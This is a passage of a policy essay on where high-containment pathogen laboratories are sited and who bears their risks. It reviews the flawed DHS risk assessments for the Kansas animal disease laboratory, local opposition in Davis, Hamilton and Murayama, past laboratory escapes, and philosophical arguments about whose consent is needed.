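Some problems with modeling an outbreak had no quick solution. The United States has no compulsory national system for locating and tracking livestock, so modelers rely on county totals from a census taken every five years. Sheep can carry the disease with few visible signs. Wild animals can also catch it. After an outbreak in California in the 1920s, officials killed 22,000 deer over two years to clear the virus from one national park. The economists used sound methods, but they had to start from uncertain estimates of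 how far the disease would spread.

The committee thought that the true risk and cost could be significantly higher than DHS's figures. If the annual rate were twice as high, the chance over 50 years would rise from 70 percent to 91 percent.

### The 2012 assessment

The National Research Council's second committee called the revised assessment a substantial improvement, with clearer descriptions and more conventional methods. The estimated risk had also fallen enormously:

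| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure covers | An outbreak caused by virus leaving on an object or in an unprotected worker | An accidental release through any of 142 events |
| Chance over 50 years | About 70% | About 0.11% |
| Chance in one year | 2.4%, or 1 in 42 | 0.002%, or 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely cause | Human error | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The annual rate fell by a factor of about 1,100, but the 50-year probability fell by a factor of only about 640, because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent however high the annual rate is. The fall would be even steeper if both figures covered the same events, because the 2012 figure includes natural disasters as well as workers' mistakes and counts releases whether or not an animal becomes infected.

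DHS calculated that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely than everyday operations to release the virus. Operations accounted for about one twenty-first of the total risk, or one release in almost a million years. In 2010, the estimated risk from just two everyday routes was an outbreak about once in 42 years, so the estimate for ordinary accidents fell by a factor of more than 20,000 in two years.

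### How much of the fall came from better engineering

Some of it may have. In 2010 DHS had only early design documents, but by November 2011 it could show the committee plans that were about 65 percent complete. The committee thought these plans sound and in line with international standards, and it stressed that a bad risk assessment did not mean a bad design. (Auditors later found faults in the finished building.)

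But DHS did not seem to have included all the improvements in its calculations. For example, the engineers had strengthened the building against tornadoes, while DHS assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available virus, so that improvement can't explain any of the fall. Strengthening the building also does little to prevent a worker from carrying virus out in his nose.

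Neither DHS nor the council worked out how much of the reduction came from the design and how much from new assumptions. If engineering had made the laboratory ten times safer, a further factor of about 110 would still have to come from other changes. The committee thought several of the assumptions were too favorable.

One assumption in DHS's risk calculation was that workers in Kansas would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. DHS gave little justification for this, and its error rates did not seem to come from published research or experience. The calculation also left out some of the ways a mistake could lead to a release.

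DHS had also treated some failures as independent when they could have a common cause. Suppose each of two barriers fails on one occasion in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one occasion in a million. But if one in ten of the first barrier's failures comes from a power cut or poor maintenance that also disables the second, both fail on about one occasion in 10,000. The risk of both failing is then a hundred times higher, even though each barrier still fails on only one occasion in 1,000.

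Small errors of this kind compound because an accident usually requires several failures, and analysts multiply the probabilities of those failures. If three of the probabilities are each ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low, which is close to the difference between the two assessments. The committee complained that DHS called such values conservative and sometimes chose the figure that gave the lowest risk when other data supported a higher one.

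For natural disasters, DHS instead overestimated the risk. It used a measure of slow ground shaking that matters more for tall buildings than for a low laboratory, which inflated the earthquake hazard by perhaps a factor of 20. Ignoring the building's strength could have raised the estimated chance of a release by several more orders of magnitude. With these errors corrected, everyday mistakes, rather than earthquakes, would probably again appear to be the main danger, as they had in 2010.

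The committee concluded that DHS had still underestimated the risk of release and infection. It found the very low probabilities inconsistent with experience of most complex industrial systems, and it could not reproduce many of the results. DHS had not tested how much its results changed when its assumptions changed. The committee therefore judged the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" and not a sufficient basis for judging the laboratory's risks.

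The council gave no estimate of its own. Since the design had improved but the new assumptions were too optimistic, the true risk probably lay between the two estimates. Assuming the same $9 billion to $50 billion in damage, the 2012 rate gives an expected loss of about $200,000 to $1.1 million a year, compared with hundreds of millions under the 2010 rate. This difference is large enough that the choice of estimate could determine whether someone thought the laboratory's benefits outweighed its dangers.

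For the low estimate, DHS assumed that the country would have much better surveillance, vaccines and emergency plans by the time the laboratory opened, which it then expected in 2020. The committee warned that the risks and consequences would be substantially greater without these improvements, and that the results would hold only if the government kept paying for maintenance and staff.

### A smaller laboratory, or none in Kansas

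In April 2012, DHS's under secretary for science, Tara O'Toole, told another council committee that DHS had not yet found the money for the building. Her division's budget had fallen by 53 percent. DHS had once hoped to sell Plum Island to help pay for the new laboratory, but the property's value had collapsed.

She asked the committee to compare three options: build the Kansas laboratory as designed, build a smaller one, or keep Plum Island and rely on foreign laboratories for BSL-4 work with livestock.

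The National Research Council found serious problems with the last option. Plum Island's large-animal rooms were substandard, and the island was expensive to maintain. DHS said it could not add BSL-4 work there because politicians and residents would not accept it. Canada's laboratory was short of space, and a foreign government might have other priorities in an emergency. Newsday reported that the committee had rejected keeping the laboratory on Plum Island, but the committee insisted that the government support the island until a replacement was ready, because nobody else in the country could study the live virus.

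The committee was more open to a smaller central laboratory that shared work with others. Universities and agencies had built many high-containment laboratories since 2004, and a network of them could protect the country and perhaps save money. The committee was surprised that DHS had no plan for a smaller building in case of budget cuts. DHS staff said that any redesign, even for a smaller building, would cost more. The committee did not have enough information to check this, but it noted that the planned laboratory was much more expensive than comparable ones, partly because the building had to be strengthened for the Kansas site.

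The comparison focused on what laboratories the country needed and largely left out the safety of the site. The committee wrote that concerns about bringing foot-and-mouth research to the mainland remained, and it called for a broader assessment that included location and risk. By then, GAO had compared the island with the mainland but had no power over the choice of site, and the two committees that reviewed the risk calculations could not consider other sites.

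Congress made DHS calculate the risk twice, and reviewers found both calculations inadequate. DHS still went ahead in Kansas, and the building eventually cost about $110 million more than the 2012 estimate.

### Where the modeled losses fall

The Biodefense Knowledge Center's 2008 simulations, which GAO reported, show who would pay for an outbreak. The figures are averages, in millions of dollars, for an outbreak that starts on one farm near each site:

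| Site | Lost foreign trade | Disruption to the industry | Direct cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 3,100 | 1,001 | 97 |
| Texas | 3,100 | 940 | 93 |
| North Carolina | 3,000 | 430 | 95 |
| Mississippi | 3,100 | 216 | 94 |
| Georgia | 3,100 | 154 | 94 |
| Plum Island, New York | 2,700 | 31 | 93 |

Lost exports make up about three quarters of the Kansas total of $4.2 billion. These losses vary little from site to site because other countries would ban livestock products from the whole United States. A pork exporter a thousand miles from Manhattan, Kansas, would lose sales even if no animal in the exporter's own state fell ill.

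DHS used this similarity to argue that location hardly mattered, but the other losses differ sharply. Disruption to the industry is more than 30 times as large for Kansas as for Plum Island because many more animals and livestock markets are near the Kansas site.

Location could also affect exports. Under international rules, a country can close off the infected area as a containment zone and resume exports from everywhere else. GAO thought an island might need a smaller zone with few or no animals in it. The simulations left this out, so they may have understated Plum Island's advantage.

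They also left out price changes. Some of the unsold meat would go to American shoppers at lower prices, and chicken producers might gain as people avoided beef and pork. Ranchers who had never exported could still lose money as prices fell.

The simulated outbreaks were small and lasted about seven weeks on average. In a longer outbreak, domestic losses could exceed the lost exports, but they would still extend far beyond the host community. Only about 10 percent of American cattle live within 200 miles of Manhattan, Kansas, an area one and a half times the size of the state. The seven states that DHS treated as the likely outbreak area in 2012 hold about 45 percent.

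Most of the city's 50,000 residents keep no livestock, and foot-and-mouth disease would be very unlikely to make them ill. But Nipah and Hendra, the two viruses that DHS considered in its BSL-4 assessment, can kill people, and the laboratory's staff and neighbors could be among the first exposed. DHS described that danger only in words, and the council found the description inadequate in both 2010 and 2012.

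## Laboratories that were refused, delayed or accepted elsewhere

Opposition in Butner helped keep the animal disease laboratory out of North Carolina, and DHS built it in Kansas instead. Other towns have resisted BSL-4 laboratories, some with more power than Butner had. Their cases offer a rough test of the hypothesis that a local refusal changes where or when scientists do the work, but seldom whether they do it. If so, a refusal may protect the neighbors, but people far away will face much the same hazard.

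The hazard was similar in all the cases below. Each laboratory was meant to handle deadly human viruses such as Ebola at BSL-4, usually in a building or institute that also housed BSL-3 work.

### Davis, California

In February 2003 the University of California, Davis, applied for the same grants that later paid for the Boston laboratory. It wanted a $200 million building on its campus, next to the veterinary teaching hospital, and said the space would be mostly BSL-2 and BSL-3.

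News & Review's *Is it safe?* reported that the city would have little formal say. The council was undecided at first. On February 5, a motion to oppose the laboratory failed 3 to 2, and the council voted 4 to 1 to ask for more information instead, according to UC Davis' *Council considers letter opposing lab*. Days after the university applied, the press learned from a leak that a monkey had escaped from one of its laboratories, perhaps into the sewers. Mayor Susie Boyd soon turned against the project, News & Review's *The selling of the biolab* reported. The council then wrote to NIH that the laboratory would "remain an unwelcome project," according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), and Senator Barbara Boxer withdrew her support, according to the Ecology Center's *When It's Ebola, NIMBY Makes Sense*.

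The lost monkey was some evidence of how the university looked after its animals and how promptly it told people about mistakes, but poor evidence of how well a BSL-4 suite would hold a virus.

UC Davis asked NIH whether it could use another site if its proposal scored well. The city of Winters and Yuba County had expressed interest, while West Sacramento had declined. NIH replied that moving off campus would change the scope of the project, so it would not allow it, according to UC Davis' *NIH will not support lab off campus*. If opponents in Davis blocked the laboratory, it could therefore go only to a rival applicant, of which there were at least six, and not to a willing town nearby.

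NIH gave the two grants for national laboratories to Boston and Galveston. According to Brickley's *West coast BSL competition heats up*, NIH had wanted at least one of the laboratories on the West Coast, and Davis had been a strong contender. The opposition therefore probably hurt the Davis bid, though NIH may also have thought the winning proposals were better science. The Boston laboratory went to Albany Street, where neighbors also opposed it.

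NIH had many other building projects under way, so one town's refusal could do little to slow its expansion. Miller (2004), in *Following up, part 3*, reported that NIH had committed $500 million to build 20 times as much BSL-4 space as it already had, without first assessing the need.

### Galveston, Texas

The University of Texas Medical Branch received $174 million for its national laboratory, and Galveston had no dispute comparable to Boston's. The laboratory opened in November 2008, two months after builders finished the one in Boston. Boston University did not get its last BSL-4 approval until December 2017. The two laboratories had the same sponsor and came out of the same grant competition, so the nine-year gap roughly measures how long lawsuits and local approvals delayed the one in Boston.

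Galveston is on a hurricane-prone coast. The designers sank the building's supports 120 feet into the ground and put every laboratory at least 30 feet above the level of a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. They designed the building to withstand a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest category.

These measures address the danger specific to Galveston, which may not be the main danger to people elsewhere. NIH calculated that most of the public risk in Boston came from unnoticed infections among staff, which deeper foundations do not prevent. If the Boston figures are a fair guide, the safety of people outside Texas depends much more on how staff work and report accidents than on whether the building is on the coast.

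### Hamilton, Montana

The Boston residents had wanted NIH to consider less crowded places. Some residents of Hamilton, where NIH has its Rocky Mountain Laboratories, didn't want a BSL-4 laboratory either, although the town had only 3,705 people in 2000 and its county had 18 people per square mile.

*Rocky Mountain Laboratories* (Tucknott, 2006), a master's thesis on the opposition, describes the town's long and mixed history with the institution. One former scientist remembered that almost everyone who worked there in the 1960s eventually caught Q fever, a bacterial disease. Laundry workers outside the laboratory also caught it from contaminated laundry. But when a federal commission proposed closing the laboratory in 1983, local officials and residents helped save it. Its jobs paid an average of $41,600 in the early 2000s, when income per person in Montana was $17,151.

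In January 2002 NIH announced a new building with BSL-4 space. NIH owned the campus, wrote the environmental study and made the final decision, so residents had to rely on NEPA. Their comments led NIH to replace its short environmental assessment with a full impact statement, which took until the spring of 2004. Tucknott interviewed ten opponents and found that they strongly distrusted the approval process. Some believed NIH had decided in advance. Such a small, one-sided sample can't show what the town as a whole thought.

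NIH approved the building in June 2004. It wrote in its *Integrated Research Facility Record of Decision* (2004) that it had studied no other site in detail because only Hamilton had the staff and experience it wanted for research on diseases carried by ticks and fleas. It also called the risk to the community "negligible." Three years later, the National Research Council objected to the use of that word in the Boston draft.

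Opponents sued in August 2004. The judge denied them a trial and ordered mediation, which soon produced a settlement. According to Tucknott, its terms were these:

- The laboratory would give county doctors a list of the pathogens it studied.
- It would report safety incidents to safety officers inside and outside the laboratory.
- A backup isolation room, 75 miles away, would be available after an accident.
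- The laboratory would stop burning non-medical waste by the fall of 2005.
- Nobody would use the pathogens as biological weapons.

The last promise required no new concession from NIH, which had already said the same in June. The rule on burning waste is still in place, and Rocky Mountain Laboratories' *RML Waste Management Plan* (2023) cites the settlement as the reason for it.

Construction began in September 2004, only about a month after opponents sued to stop it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2009). Most of the year's delay that High Country News' *Biohazard lab takes shape* attributed to the lawsuits therefore probably came from the longer environmental study. The article also reported that the lawsuits won only better information about research and accidents, but residents won seats on the committee that approves the laboratory's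 experiments as well. A membership chart from NIH marks the seats that the settlement requires, including one for a local health officer, one for county public health and one for the opponents' coalition.

The holders of these three seats vote on individual projects. At a March 2026 meeting, according to the minutes (NIH, 2026), the committee approved a mosquito colony on condition that the eggs were screened for pathogens before they arrived. It also sent back a test of a method for killing dangerous bacteria because the results were unclear. Only one of the three seat holders, the county public health member, attended. The committee can only review work that researchers submit, and Mountain Journal has since reported that prosecutors charged two of the laboratory's researchers with smuggling monkeypox samples into the country.

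### Murayama and Nagasaki, Japan

Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases finished a BSL-4 laboratory in 1981 at its Murayama branch in Musashimurayama, a city in western Tokyo. It was the fifth in the world, according to *Communication for BSL-4 Laboratories* (Hayashi, 2020). But a dispute over the safety of a similar laboratory planned in Tsukuba had alarmed the neighbors, and the city mishandled the institute's notice about the building. A freeze on the laboratory's operation became a pledge in the mayoral election. The institute ran the laboratory at BSL-3 instead. For decades the city asked each new health minister to keep BSL-4 work out and to move the laboratory elsewhere.

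The minister designates the laboratories that may hold the most dangerous pathogens, so the city's power seems to have been political rather than legal. That power lasted until late 2014, when a traveler from West Africa arrived at Tokyo's Haneda airport with a fever. He did not have Ebola, but the scare drew attention to the unused laboratory. The minister visited the mayor, and in January 2015 the institute began meeting with a council of neighbors, school representatives, experts and officials.

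Hayashi thought the council gave residents little real influence. The institute chaired it, set most of the agenda and supplied all the documents, and the council had no procedure for making decisions. Members could ask questions, but never got to properly examine why the laboratory had to be in their city. In its standard letter to ministers, the city had once asked for a halt until citizens agreed. It dropped that phrase in a revision after the 2011 earthquake and afterwards asked only that the government win their "understanding."

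The mayor and the ministry reached an agreement on August 3, 2015. Shen (2015), in *Ebola Spurs Creation of Japan's First Maximum-Security Biolab*, reported the conditions that the institute would be open about its operations, report any accident, and limit BSL-4 work to diagnosing and treating patients. The ministry also began budgeting roughly 100 million to 300 million yen a year for local safety projects. These included repairs to school gymnasiums that serve as emergency shelters, security cameras, a park, and an emergency road that children use as a shortcut to school. Hayashi worried that these benefits would discourage the neighbors from criticizing the laboratory.

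The viruses came later, as Tokyo prepared for the 2020 Olympics. Ryall reported that the institute asked to import five types, including Ebola, Marburg and Lassa, and that the mayor accepted this over residents' objections. Residents feared that a virus could escape through the air vents or in an earthquake. According to AsiaNews' *Japan to import lethal viruses to prepare for the Olympics*, experts replied that these fevers spread only from person to person, so airborne exposure posed no risk. That reply addressed the air vents, but not the possibility that an infected worker could carry a virus out of the building.

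The viruses arrived in September 2019, 38 years after the building was finished. At a public meeting afterwards, a resident asked whether the institute needed live virus, given modern genetic tests and published sequences. Boston residents had asked NIH a similar question in 2010.

Nagasaki University meanwhile planned a larger, more modern laboratory for the basic research that the 2015 agreement kept out of Murayama. Residents opposed it too. The prefecture and the city nonetheless told the university in November 2016 that they would work with it, and the university expected to start research in fiscal 2020, according to The Japan Times (2016). Nagasaki University's undated *Basic information about the BSL-4 facility* includes the question of when the university plans to bring in the most dangerous pathogens, so they had evidently not arrived when it was written.

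### Saskatoon, Canada

The Vaccine and Infectious Disease Organization (VIDO) at the University of Saskatchewan is adding laboratories at Containment Level 4, the Canadian equivalent of BSL-4. In late September 2026 they were not yet operating and still had to meet federal requirements, according to VIDO's *Containment Level 4 in Saskatoon* (2026). Volker Gerdts of VIDO told Global News in June that he expected federal certification in 2027. VIDO currently works at levels up to 3, and Canada's only level 4 laboratories are in a federal center in Winnipeg.

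Local people can put questions to VIDO through its Community Liaison Committee, which VIDO describes as a place to share information and discuss its work. The Public Health Agency of Canada regulates the laboratories, along with the Canadian Food Inspection Agency for animal pathogens. The University of Saskatchewan said it had held sessions with local groups, online forums and an open house to "improve awareness and gain support" for the project. Hayashi criticized a similar approach at Murayama, where the talks began after the outcome had been chosen. Saskatoon residents may well be content with the laboratory, but the committee gives them no obvious way to stop it if they are not.

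### Does refusal stop the work?

Galveston and Saskatoon are not tests of the hypothesis, because neither place refused a laboratory. Davis fits the hypothesis, as Butner did, because the sponsor built its laboratory elsewhere. Hamilton also fits, because NIH built there after a delay.

The refusal at Murayama left the world with one fewer working BSL-4 laboratory for 38 years, rather than pushing the work abroad. Local opposition also held the Tsukuba laboratory to BSL-3, so nobody in Japan could work with live Ebola virus for more than three decades. Scientists in other rich countries did such work in those years, but their governments had built laboratories for their own reasons and would presumably have done so even if Murayama had opened. People everywhere were spared whatever risk Murayama would have added, but they also lost whatever its scientists would have learned.

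The sponsors' circumstances probably explain much of the difference. NIH had money for two national laboratories and at least seven applicants, so losing one site did not reduce the number it could build. The Japanese government had a finished building, no other community willing to host the laboratory and, until 2014, no emergency that made the delay embarrassing. An epidemic in West Africa and the approach of the Olympics were then enough to end the refusal.

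These cases may also make local refusal look less effective than it is. A university that quietly drops its plan after early complaints leaves little to write about, so the best-known disputes tend to involve sponsors who were determined to build.

As in Boston, local opponents mostly opposed BSL-4 work. The freeze at Murayama kept out Ebola but allowed BSL-3 work, which can involve pathogens more likely than Ebola to spread to other countries.

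### What the concessions were worth

In Hamilton and Murayama, residents who could not stop the laboratory got something in return:

| Concession | Where | Value to neighbors | Value to people far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of pathogens for local doctors | Hamilton | Faster diagnosis | Some, if a doctor catches the first case |
| Isolation room for use after an accident | Hamilton | Keeps an exposed worker away from others | Some, for the same reason |
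| Accident reports to outsiders | Hamilton, Murayama | Earlier warning | Some, if officials pass the warning on quickly |
| BSL-4 work limited to diagnosis and treatment | Murayama | Fewer chances of an accident | Some, but none for BSL-3 agents |
| Seats on the committee that approves projects | Hamilton | A vote on each experiment | Depends on what the members look for |
| Shelters, cameras, a park and a road | Murayama | Considerable | None |
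| No burning of ordinary waste | Hamilton | Cleaner air | None |

The list for doctors cost the laboratory almost nothing and may be one of the most useful items for people far from Hamilton. A local doctor who knows what the laboratory handles is more likely to suspect the right disease in a sick worker in time to isolate them. But this works only if the worker sees a local doctor and mentions the job, and a worker who falls ill on a trip may do neither.

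The limit on research at Murayama could also protect people elsewhere, because fewer experiments mean fewer accidents. But the limit may be hard to maintain. By the end of 2019 the institute was proposing research with its imported viruses. Part of this research involved antibody tests, which could count as diagnosis, and developing a test is not clearly distinct from studying a virus.

The committee seats in Hamilton could matter most. In March 2026 the committee discussed whether the mosquito project might create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and agreed that it would not. If the committee is wrong about a later project, people on any continent could be harmed, but its outside voting members are mostly there to represent one Montana county.

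## Who would bear the harm and who was asked

Residents of one Montana county have seats on the Hamilton committee because their neighbors sued. Whether they are the right people to ask depends on how far the harm from an accident can spread. Known and suspected escapes have ranged in reach from a few animal pens to the whole world.

### How far escapes have spread

| Release | Where the disease went | Toll |
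|---|---|---|
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Plum Island, 1978 | Animal pens on the island | No farms |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | People within about 4 km, livestock up to 50 km away | At least 66 deaths |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, England, 2007 | Eight farms in the Surrey area | About £100 million in losses to farmers |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Beijing and Anhui Province, about 900 km away | 11 cases, one death |
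| H1N1 influenza, 1977 (disputed origin) | Worldwide | Uncertain, but one estimate is 700,000 deaths |

In September 1978, cattle in pens outside the Plum Island laboratory caught foot-and-mouth disease. Staff killed the animals on the island, and the virus never reached the mainland. GAO cited the episode thirty years later when it told Congress that an island can keep a release from spreading, though it does not prevent one.

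The wind carried the anthrax that struck Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. More than a decade later, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from a compensation list, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. Of the 66 patients they could map, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran downwind from a military microbiology facility to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle died in six villages. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, so the harm was confined to the cloud's path. Even so, the victims included five people who lived and worked elsewhere and had only come to an army base in the strip for daytime classes.

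At Pirbright, in Surrey, live virus probably leaked from old drains, and trucks then carried contaminated mud past the farms. Iain Anderson, who reviewed the outbreak for the British government, called it "an avoidable event that should never have happened," according to Farmers Weekly's *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak*. The £100 million estimate appears in *Pirbright FMD report* (2020), a statement by the Organic Research Centre, an advocacy group that thought Anderson had been too kind to the government. Eight farms can't have lost that much by themselves, so most of the loss must have fallen on farmers whose animals were healthy but who could not move or sell them. The European Union stopped imports of livestock and fresh meat from all of Great Britain, so sheep farmers as far away as Scotland lost their markets.

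Two students at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing fell ill with SARS in the spring of 2004, although neither had entered its BSL-3 laboratory that year. According to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, investigators thought the most likely source was virus that researchers had treated with chemicals to kill it, then used in an ordinary laboratory without checking that it was dead. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* nonetheless lists the Beijing infections under BSL-3. A city ban on high-containment laboratories would not have covered the ordinary laboratory where the students probably caught SARS.

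One of the students came from Anhui Province. Doctors took about four weeks to recognize her illness, and in that time she infected her mother and a nurse. The nurse infected three relatives and two patients in her ward. Blood tests later showed that two more laboratory workers had been infected, apparently in February. Only the student's mother died. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's bulletin *SARS Update—April 26, 2004* (2004) placed her death in Anhui, far from the laboratory.

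Officials ended the outbreak within a month by quarantining 862 people. The quarantine worked partly because people with SARS do not infect others before they have symptoms, as WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* explained at the time. People with influenza often infect others before they have symptoms, so a quarantine that would stop SARS may come too late to stop influenza.

The 1977 influenza shows how far such a virus could spread. That May, doctors in northern China found an H1N1 strain, a type that had vanished from people twenty years earlier. It reached the Soviet Union by November and soon spread around the world, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to H1N1 before. Its genes closely matched those of strains from about 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so somebody had probably kept the virus in a freezer. Soviet and Chinese laboratory directors told the World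 Health Organization (WHO) that they had not worked with H1N1 recently. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) considers a vaccine trial gone wrong more likely than a simple laboratory accident. Nobody has identified the laboratory or the trial, so the host community is still unknown.

Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. If it came from a laboratory, the escape was by far the most harmful on record. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence best supported an animal origin but did not settle the question, Health Policy Watch reported. WHO's director-general said that China had withheld early viral sequences and information about laboratories in Wuhan, and that all hypotheses had to stay open, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants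 under monitoring*. US intelligence agencies are divided. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the laboratory theory, quotes a January 2025 memo. According to Hart, the CIA and the Department of Energy favored a research-related incident with low confidence and the FBI with moderate confidence, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored contact with an animal. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact. In November 2026 the director of NIH asked a journal to investigate who wrote an influential 2020 paper that had argued against a laboratory origin. An opinion column, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026), replied that no scientific evidence for a leak had ever emerged.

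Any record of laboratory accidents is incomplete. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, itself a catalogue of accidents, warns that no earlier list is complete, partly because their case studies rely on laboratories to report their own mistakes. Some escapes are also easier to recognize than others. Doctors noticed the 1977 virus because it had not circulated for twenty years. If a laboratory worker went home with a strain that was already circulating, the case would look like any other winter illness. The escapes most likely to spread may therefore be among the hardest to detect.

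*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count for 2000 to 2021 in which three quarters of the escapes involved pathogens in risk group 3, which laboratories mostly handle at BSL-3. Only about one in fifteen involved risk group 4, which includes Ebola. The percentages appear to come from only 16 escapes, split twelve, three and one. The count also doesn't show that BSL-3 work is riskier per hour than BSL-4 work, because laboratories do much more of it.

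### Why the host community is the wrong size

Direct exposure falls with distance. The victims of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak were downwind, and NIH expected that even a person at the fence of the Boston laboratory would inhale almost no pathogen after an earthquake. Secondary infections instead spread between people during family visits, in hospital wards and on trains. NIH found that, because people commute, the Boston laboratory's neighbors were no more likely than people farther away to catch a secondary infection.

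These two kinds of exposure lead to different answers about who should decide. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 neighbors each face a one in a million chance a year of dying because of a laboratory, mostly from direct exposure, while eight billion other people each face a one in a billion chance. Each neighbor's risk is a thousand times a stranger's. But the expected number of deaths is 0.05 a year among the neighbors and 8 a year among everyone else, which is 160 times as many.

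In a local vote on this laboratory, the host community would have all the votes but less than one percent of the expected deaths. Everyone else whom an accident could harm would have no vote. That share depends on the pathogen. For anthrax, nearly all the danger would be local, so a local vote would represent the people at risk well.

In the actual disputes, people's influence had little to do with how much of the harm they might bear:

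| Group | What it could lose | What say it had |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory workers | Their health, usually first | They could decline the job |
| Boston's neighbors | Health and freedom of movement | Hearings, lawsuits and votes for city officials |
| Ranchers near Manhattan, Kansas | Their herds | Comments and letters from producers' groups |
| Livestock exporters in other states | Foreign sales | National farm groups and their members of Congress |
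| Americans far from Boston | Health, in an epidemic | Votes for Congress, which funded NIH |
| People in other countries | Health, in a pandemic | They could send NIH a comment |

Most of the modeled cost of a foot-and-mouth outbreak in Kansas would fall on the American livestock industry, including exporters, so Congress represented most of the people who would pay. No legislature represents most of the people who would be at risk if a human pandemic started in Boston.

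### Whether everyone affected must agree

One response is to give everyone at risk a vote. The political philosopher Robert Goodin worked out the full implications of this idea in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He started from the principle of affected interests, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is circular in its simplest form. Someone in Lagos might one day catch a virus from a laboratory in Boston if Boston accepts it, but may be unaffected if Boston refuses. Who is affected therefore depends on the result of the vote, so the result can't be used to decide who may vote. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any of the options might affect, and accepted that this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Since that is impractical,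 he also considered limiting what a group of voters can do to outsiders.

A vote is also different from consent. If every affected person had to consent, one refusal anywhere would stop every laboratory, including those that develop vaccines. A worldwide majority could put a laboratory on Albany Street against the wishes of everybody who lives there, since Boston has only about one in 12,000 of the world's people. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposed that people's power should be proportional to what they have at stake. In the illustration above, that rule would give each neighbor a thousand votes, but all the neighbors together would still have only about 0.6 percent of the total.

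In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that being affected by a decision isn't enough to entitle someone to a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters a great deal to all four, but none of them should get a vote on whom she marries.

Defenders of the principle can answer that a rejected suitor loses something he never had a right to, whereas a person infected by a laboratory's virus suffers an injury. This is a good answer, but it narrows the principle from all interests to protection against harm. If the principle covers every small risk, it also demands too much, because drivers impose risks on pedestrians without asking them. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, suggested a solution in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), arguing that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that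 works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, get food deliveries and ambulances in return for the risk from traffic. For a person in Lagos, the equivalent question is whether the research in Boston will ever produce a treatment that reaches Lagos.

Hansson's test requires someone to work out what distant people gain, though it does not require a world referendum. NIH's supplementary risk assessment, however, studied dangers at three American sites.

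### Whether a national government may decide for everyone

Federal agencies made the final decision in both disputes, and few of the officials involved seem to have thought this needed defending. The case for letting government decide is fairly strong. Governments routinely approve dams, airports and vaccines without asking each person at risk. They can hire experts and compare sites, and voters can remove them. A neighborhood veto would let a few thousand people block research that might protect millions. Congress used this kind of authority when it ordered a permit for foot-and-mouth work on the mainland.

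An elected government answers only to its own voters. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If a pandemic from an American laboratory spread evenly, about 24 of every 25 victims would be foreigners, while the United States would keep the jobs and get new drugs first. A government in that position has a reason to accept more risk than the world as a whole would.

Supporters of leaving these decisions to national governments can argue that the risk is reciprocal. Americans are exposed to risk from laboratories in China, Russia and France, just as people there are exposed to risk from American ones, and everyone can use published results. But this exchange is fair only among countries that run such laboratories. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project, at King's College London and George Mason University, found existing or planned BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries. The other 160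 or so impose no comparable risk in return. They might still benefit from vaccines, though in 2021 many waited months for COVID-19 doses while richer countries vaccinated their own people.

National authority suits the Kansas laboratory better than the Boston one, because the harm from foot-and-mouth disease would mostly stay within the United States. Other countries would refuse American livestock and meat, but border controls do much less to stop influenza.

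In principle, a national government could also decide how many laboratories the country needs, which no town can do. GAO found in 2009 that nobody in the federal government had done so. An agency that uses national power to decide one site at a time considers only a small part of the problem.

### What the neighbors are owed

Many writers on hazardous facilities think the host community should have its own say, whatever the rest of the country wants. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher of science, has argued for decades that people should not have to live beside a dangerous site without their free and informed consent. In 2012 the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, a federal advisory panel, recommended a "consent-based" approach to storing nuclear waste. By then the government had spent decades and billions of dollars on a repository in Nevada, which the state opposed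 throughout.

With pathogens, the argument rests on who is exposed first and who is quarantined. After the Beijing accident, officials quarantined 747 people in the city (87 percent of the total) and 115 in Anhui. An early count of contacts under medical observation, a looser category, was 640 in Beijing (about 64 percent) and 353 in Anhui. By either measure, people near the laboratory bore most of the restrictions imposed to protect everyone else, and nearly all of them turned out to be healthy.

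When a laboratory needs a town's consent, the town can be paid to give it. Nuclear waste mostly stays where it is buried, so a town that accepts it for the jobs mainly puts its own residents at risk. An accident at a laboratory for contagious diseases could also harm people elsewhere, who receive none of the money. The neighbors of the Murayama laboratory got a park and repaired gymnasiums, but their agreement did not make the arrangement any fairer to the rest of Japan.

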